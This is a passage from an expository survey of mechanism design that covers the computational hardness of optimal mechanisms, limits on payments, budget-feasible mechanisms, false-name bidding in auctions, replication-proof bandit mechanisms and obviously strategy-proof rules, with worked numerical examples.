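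With $n$ goods and two possible values for each, there are $2^n$ kinds of buyer. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about computation, no fast method can find and run the best mechanism, whatever its format. This is true even for one buyer whose values for different goods are independent. *On the Complexity of Simple and Optimal Deterministic Mechanisms* (2017) cites a proof that even finding the best price for all the goods as a bundle is hard.

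The known remedy is to accept less than the maximum revenue. Hart and Nisan (2013), in *Selling Multiple Correlated Goods*, report that selling two goods separately always earns at least 62 per cent of the best possible revenue if the buyer's values for them are independent. But if the values are correlated, separate sales may earn a negligible share. They measure a menu's complexity by the number of items on it, and prove that menus limited to any fixed number of items cannot guarantee a positive share of the best revenue. A seller of ten goods who sets a price for every possible combination needs a menu of 1,023 items.

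### Policies that respond over many rounds

Computation becomes harder still if the principal's strategy depends on what the agent has done. Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, study repeated Stackelberg games in which the follower's type never changes and both sides discount equally. A seller who sets prices cannot profit from learning here, but a leader in other games often can. They prove that in randomly drawn games, the chance that learning helps approaches one as the number of follower types grows. In a security game with two targets and two types of attacker, the defender earns 0.50 a round with the best fixed strategy and 0.588 with the best five-round policy.

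Just writing down such a policy takes space that grows exponentially with the number of rounds, because the policy must include a strategy for every possible sequence of responses. In tests with ten leader actions, five follower actions and two types, finding the best policy took about 90 seconds for three rounds and about an hour for four. The five-round problem was still unsolved after three hours.

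Albert and colleagues' remedy is to let the leader respond only to the first few rounds and then play a fixed strategy. When the leader learned from only the first three rounds, computing a seven-round policy took about 75 minutes. This shortcut earned the same average payoff, to two decimal places, as the best policy in the four-round games, where they could compare the two.

### Limits on payments

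A principal may also know the best payments but be unable to make them. For example, limited liability protects agents from fines by banning negative payments. In the effort example from Dütting and colleagues, the principal paid the agent 3 when the reward was 7 and nothing when it was 1. This left the agent with 0.5 on average after the cost of effort, and the principal with 3.5. If the principal could also fine the agent 3 when the reward was 1, the agent would receive 2 on average for greater effort, which is what that effort costs. Moderate effort would leave the agent worse off, because it would bring in nothing on average and cost 1. The principal would then keep 4, so the ban on fines costs it 0.5.

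*Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* (2026) finds a similar pattern when the principal judges effort by how a system the agent controls behaves over time. The best payment after evidence of low effort is generally negative if fines are allowed and zero if they are banned.

Limited liability bans negative payments, so it also rules out the up-front fees that a principal could otherwise charge an agent who does not yet know its future preferences. *Dynamic Reward Design* (2025) notes that when an agent's costs in different periods are independent, finding the best mechanism is trivial without limited liability, so the ban makes this problem difficult.

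An upper limit on payments can also remove options. Suppose two in five patients permanently have the low cost and the provider can pay at most 10 dollars a week, so it can no longer offer 8 dollars for four days and 11 for seven, which earned it 4.80 dollars per patient. If it lowered the seven-day payment to 10 dollars, low-cost patients would prefer four days for 8 dollars. If it offers only one of the two options, it earns an average of 4 dollars per patient.

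The provider can recover most of the loss with a lottery. It offers seven days for 10 dollars, or a 75 per cent chance to take four days for 8 dollars. Low-cost patients expect to gain 3 dollars either way, so a slightly lower chance makes them choose seven days. High-cost patients enter the lottery, and the provider averages about 4.60 dollars. However, it turns away a quarter of the high-cost patients, whom it could have treated at a profit.

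### Fixed budgets

A limit on total spending conflicts with truthfulness, because the payments that make people report their costs honestly usually exceed those costs. *Budget Feasible Mechanisms* (Singer, 2010) shows how far payments can exceed costs under the VCG mechanism, which pays each chosen person the highest cost they could have named and still been chosen. Suppose a provider wants to treat as many of ten patients as it can within its budget. Nine have very low costs, and the tenth has a cost equal to the entire budget. The mechanism chooses the nine and pays each of them the entire budget.

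Singer proposes a rule that keeps total payments within a budget $B$ when all patients' treatment is equally valuable. The provider finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th lowest reported cost is at most $B/k$. It treats the $k$ patients with the lowest costs and pays each of them the smaller of $B/k$ and the $(k+1)$th lowest cost.

With a budget of 100 dollars and four patients whose costs are 10, 20, 30 and 40 dollars, the provider treats three patients and pays each 33.33 dollars. If it knew the costs, it could treat all four. Singer proves that this rule always treats at least half as many patients as the provider could treat with known costs, and that no truthful rule can guarantee a larger share.

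*Budget Feasible Mechanism Design* (2012) shows that a truthful mechanism cannot always be both optimal and within budget, even with unlimited computing power. *On the Approximability of Budget Feasible Mechanisms* (2010) shows that when items have different values, no truthful mechanism without randomness can guarantee more than about 41 per cent of the best value, even with three items.

Budgets are an even greater problem when one agent controls several items and alone knows their costs. *Multidimensional Budget-Feasible Mechanism Design* (Neogi, Pashkovich and Swamy, 2025) proves that no deterministic truthful mechanism can then guarantee any fixed share of the value available with known costs. With $n$ items, even a randomised mechanism cannot guarantee more than $1/n$ of that value. These limits arise because the agent may act as a monopolist and take the whole budget for one item.

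Neogi and colleagues obtain a constant share of a lower benchmark, the value that remains after removing the largest contribution by any single agent. If the principal has only one agent, this benchmark is zero, so the guarantee is empty.

### New names and duplicate options

Any mechanism that uses an agent's history needs to recognise the agent. Suppose a provider pays new patients 11 dollars for seven days and cuts the payment to 7 dollars once a patient has revealed a low cost. A patient who can register under a new name every week avoids the cut and collects the rent of 4 dollars each time. Similarly, a buyer who refuses a fair price can avoid the penalty rounds by opening a new account. If a seller sets each bidder's reserve price from other bidders' choices, a bidder with two accounts can use one to influence the reserve price the other faces.

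A fixed menu is safer because it doesn't depend on history, but agents can still exploit it by splitting a job. If a buyer pays 8 dollars for four units and 11 for seven, a supplier could deliver four units under each of two names and collect 16 dollars.

*VCG Under False-name Attacks* (Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz, 2019) describes a similar trick in an auction of two identical items. One bidder values the pair at 0.8 and another at 1, and neither values a single item on its own. Under VCG, each winner pays the loss they cause the other bidders, so the second bidder wins both items and pays 0.8. If she instead enters under two names and bids 0.5 for one item under each, each name pays the rival's 0.8 minus the other name's 0.5, which is 0.3, and she pays 0.6 in total.

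Bidding under two names can also raise the second bidder's payment. If the rival wants only one item and values it at 0.4, the second bidder pays 0.4 under her own name but 0.8 under two names. Gafni and colleagues prove that with two bidders, honest bidding is an equilibrium whenever each bidder wants only one item with probability at least 2/3. With three or more bidders, honest bidding may not be an equilibrium for some distributions of values, even when most bidders want only one item.

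Other auctions are easier to exploit. *Sybil-Proof Diffusion Auction in Social Networks* (2022) gives an example of an auction that pays people for bringing in other bidders. One participant would receive 60 by taking part honestly, but can collect 60 under each of two names by inventing another participant.

Auction rules can remove the incentive to use false names, but this greatly limits the total value they can guarantee. Gafni and colleagues cite a theorem that, under reasonable conditions, a rule immune to false names can guarantee at most $2/(m+1)$ of the best total value with $m$ items, or 18 per cent for ten items. *Optimal Mechanism Design for Agents with DSL Strategies* (2022) adds that VCG remains vulnerable even when each extra item is worth less to a bidder than the one before. Checking identities avoids this loss but takes engineering work.

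An agent that uses only its own name can still submit copies of its options. *Replication-proof Bandit Mechanism Design with Bayesian Agents* (Shin, Esmaeili and Hajiaghayi, 2025) considers a platform that uses a bandit algorithm to choose among options submitted by agents, such as videos. Each agent receives a fixed share of the rewards from its options. UCB tries every option it receives, so an agent that submits copies gets extra trials. In earlier work, Shin and others found that agents who know how good their options are would submit unlimited copies, and that the platform's regret would then grow in proportion to $T$.

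Under UCB, even a single agent that doesn't know which of its options is best can gain by copying one. Suppose the agent has one good option and one bad one, and copies one of them at random. A second good option helps the algorithm find a good one sooner, while a second bad option slows it down. The agent gains if the first effect is larger.

Shin and colleagues prove that a rule deters such an agent from duplicating options exactly when it meets two conditions. The rule must not depend on the order or labels of the options, and copying an option at random must not increase the expected total reward. The explore-then-commit rule meets both. It tries each option a set number of times and then always uses the one with the best average. To deter several competing agents, the platform first chooses among agents and then among the chosen agent's options. The platform must know who submitted each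 option to do this, so it still has to check identities.

### When people misreport anyway

People sometimes misreport even when they have nothing to gain by it. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, tested two ways of dividing four cash prizes among four people in a random order of priority. In one version, everyone ranked the prizes, and a computer gave each person in turn the best remaining prize on their list. In the other, each person chose a remaining prize when their turn came. Honesty was the best strategy in both, yet 36 per cent of the games with rankings ended differently from how they would have if everyone had been honest, compared with 7 per cent of the games in which people chose for themselves.

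Li's explanation is that agents can more easily see that honesty is the best strategy in the second version. He calls a strategy obviously dominant if, whenever an agent could depart from it, the worst possible result of keeping to it is at least as good as the best possible result of departing. Choosing honestly from a fixed menu with guaranteed payments meets this test.

The procedure of Becker, DeGroot and Marschak does not make the best answer obvious. In the earlier example, depending on the payment drawn, a patient who honestly asks for 7 dollars may get no deal, while one who asks for 9 may be paid 20. To see that honesty is best, the patient has to compare the possible answers under every draw. The provider could instead draw the payment first, show it to the patient and ask for a yes or no. This makes the best answer obvious, but the provider learns less from a yes or no than from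 an asking price.

Misreporting also occurs when much more is at stake. *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures* (Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, 2021) studies applicants to graduate programmes in psychology in Israel. Some programmes offered places both with and without a scholarship, and applicants ranked the two separately. The scholarships came with no obligations, and the matching procedure made honest ranking the best strategy. Yet about 19 per cent of applicants to such programmes ranked a place without a scholarship above the same place with one, or left out the funded place. Weaker applicants were more likely to misreport.

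A principal who took these rankings at face value would conclude that many applicants dislike money, so a proof of incentive compatibility does not guarantee accurate data. The known remedy is to replace rankings and numerical reports with simple choices wherever possible.

### Checking a rule that learns

To use a fixed menu well, an agent only has to read it and compare the options. With a learning algorithm, the agent also has to work out how each choice would affect later payments. With four actions, there are more than a million possible sequences of choices over ten weeks. Over the 2,100 weeks of the simulated statin treatment, the number of sequences has more than 1,200 digits.

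Payment records cannot establish whether such an algorithm is truthful, because they show only what the principal paid after the agent's actual choices, not what it would have paid after different ones. Checking requires analysing the algorithm itself. Even for simple algorithms such as UCB, Shin and colleagues needed new theorems to determine whether one agent could gain by copying its options. Gafni and colleagues used computer algebra to test whether honest bidding was an equilibrium, but had to repeat the calculation for each number of bidders and each distribution. Proofs can also contain mistakes, such as the gap in Dogan and colleagues' regret bound.

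The principal can reduce this engineering cost by using an algorithm with a simple structure. If a program never uses an agent's own choices to set that agent's payments, an auditor can confirm this by checking which data the program reads, without following the rest of the calculation. If the program uses choices only after a delay, the auditor can likewise confirm that it does not read recent ones. Both checks assume that each agent has only one account.

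A fixed contract can also be hard to explain. Dütting and colleagues note that the best contract may pay less for a better result, and that small errors in the principal's assumptions can change it substantially. A linear contract is easier to understand, but in the effort example it earned the principal less.
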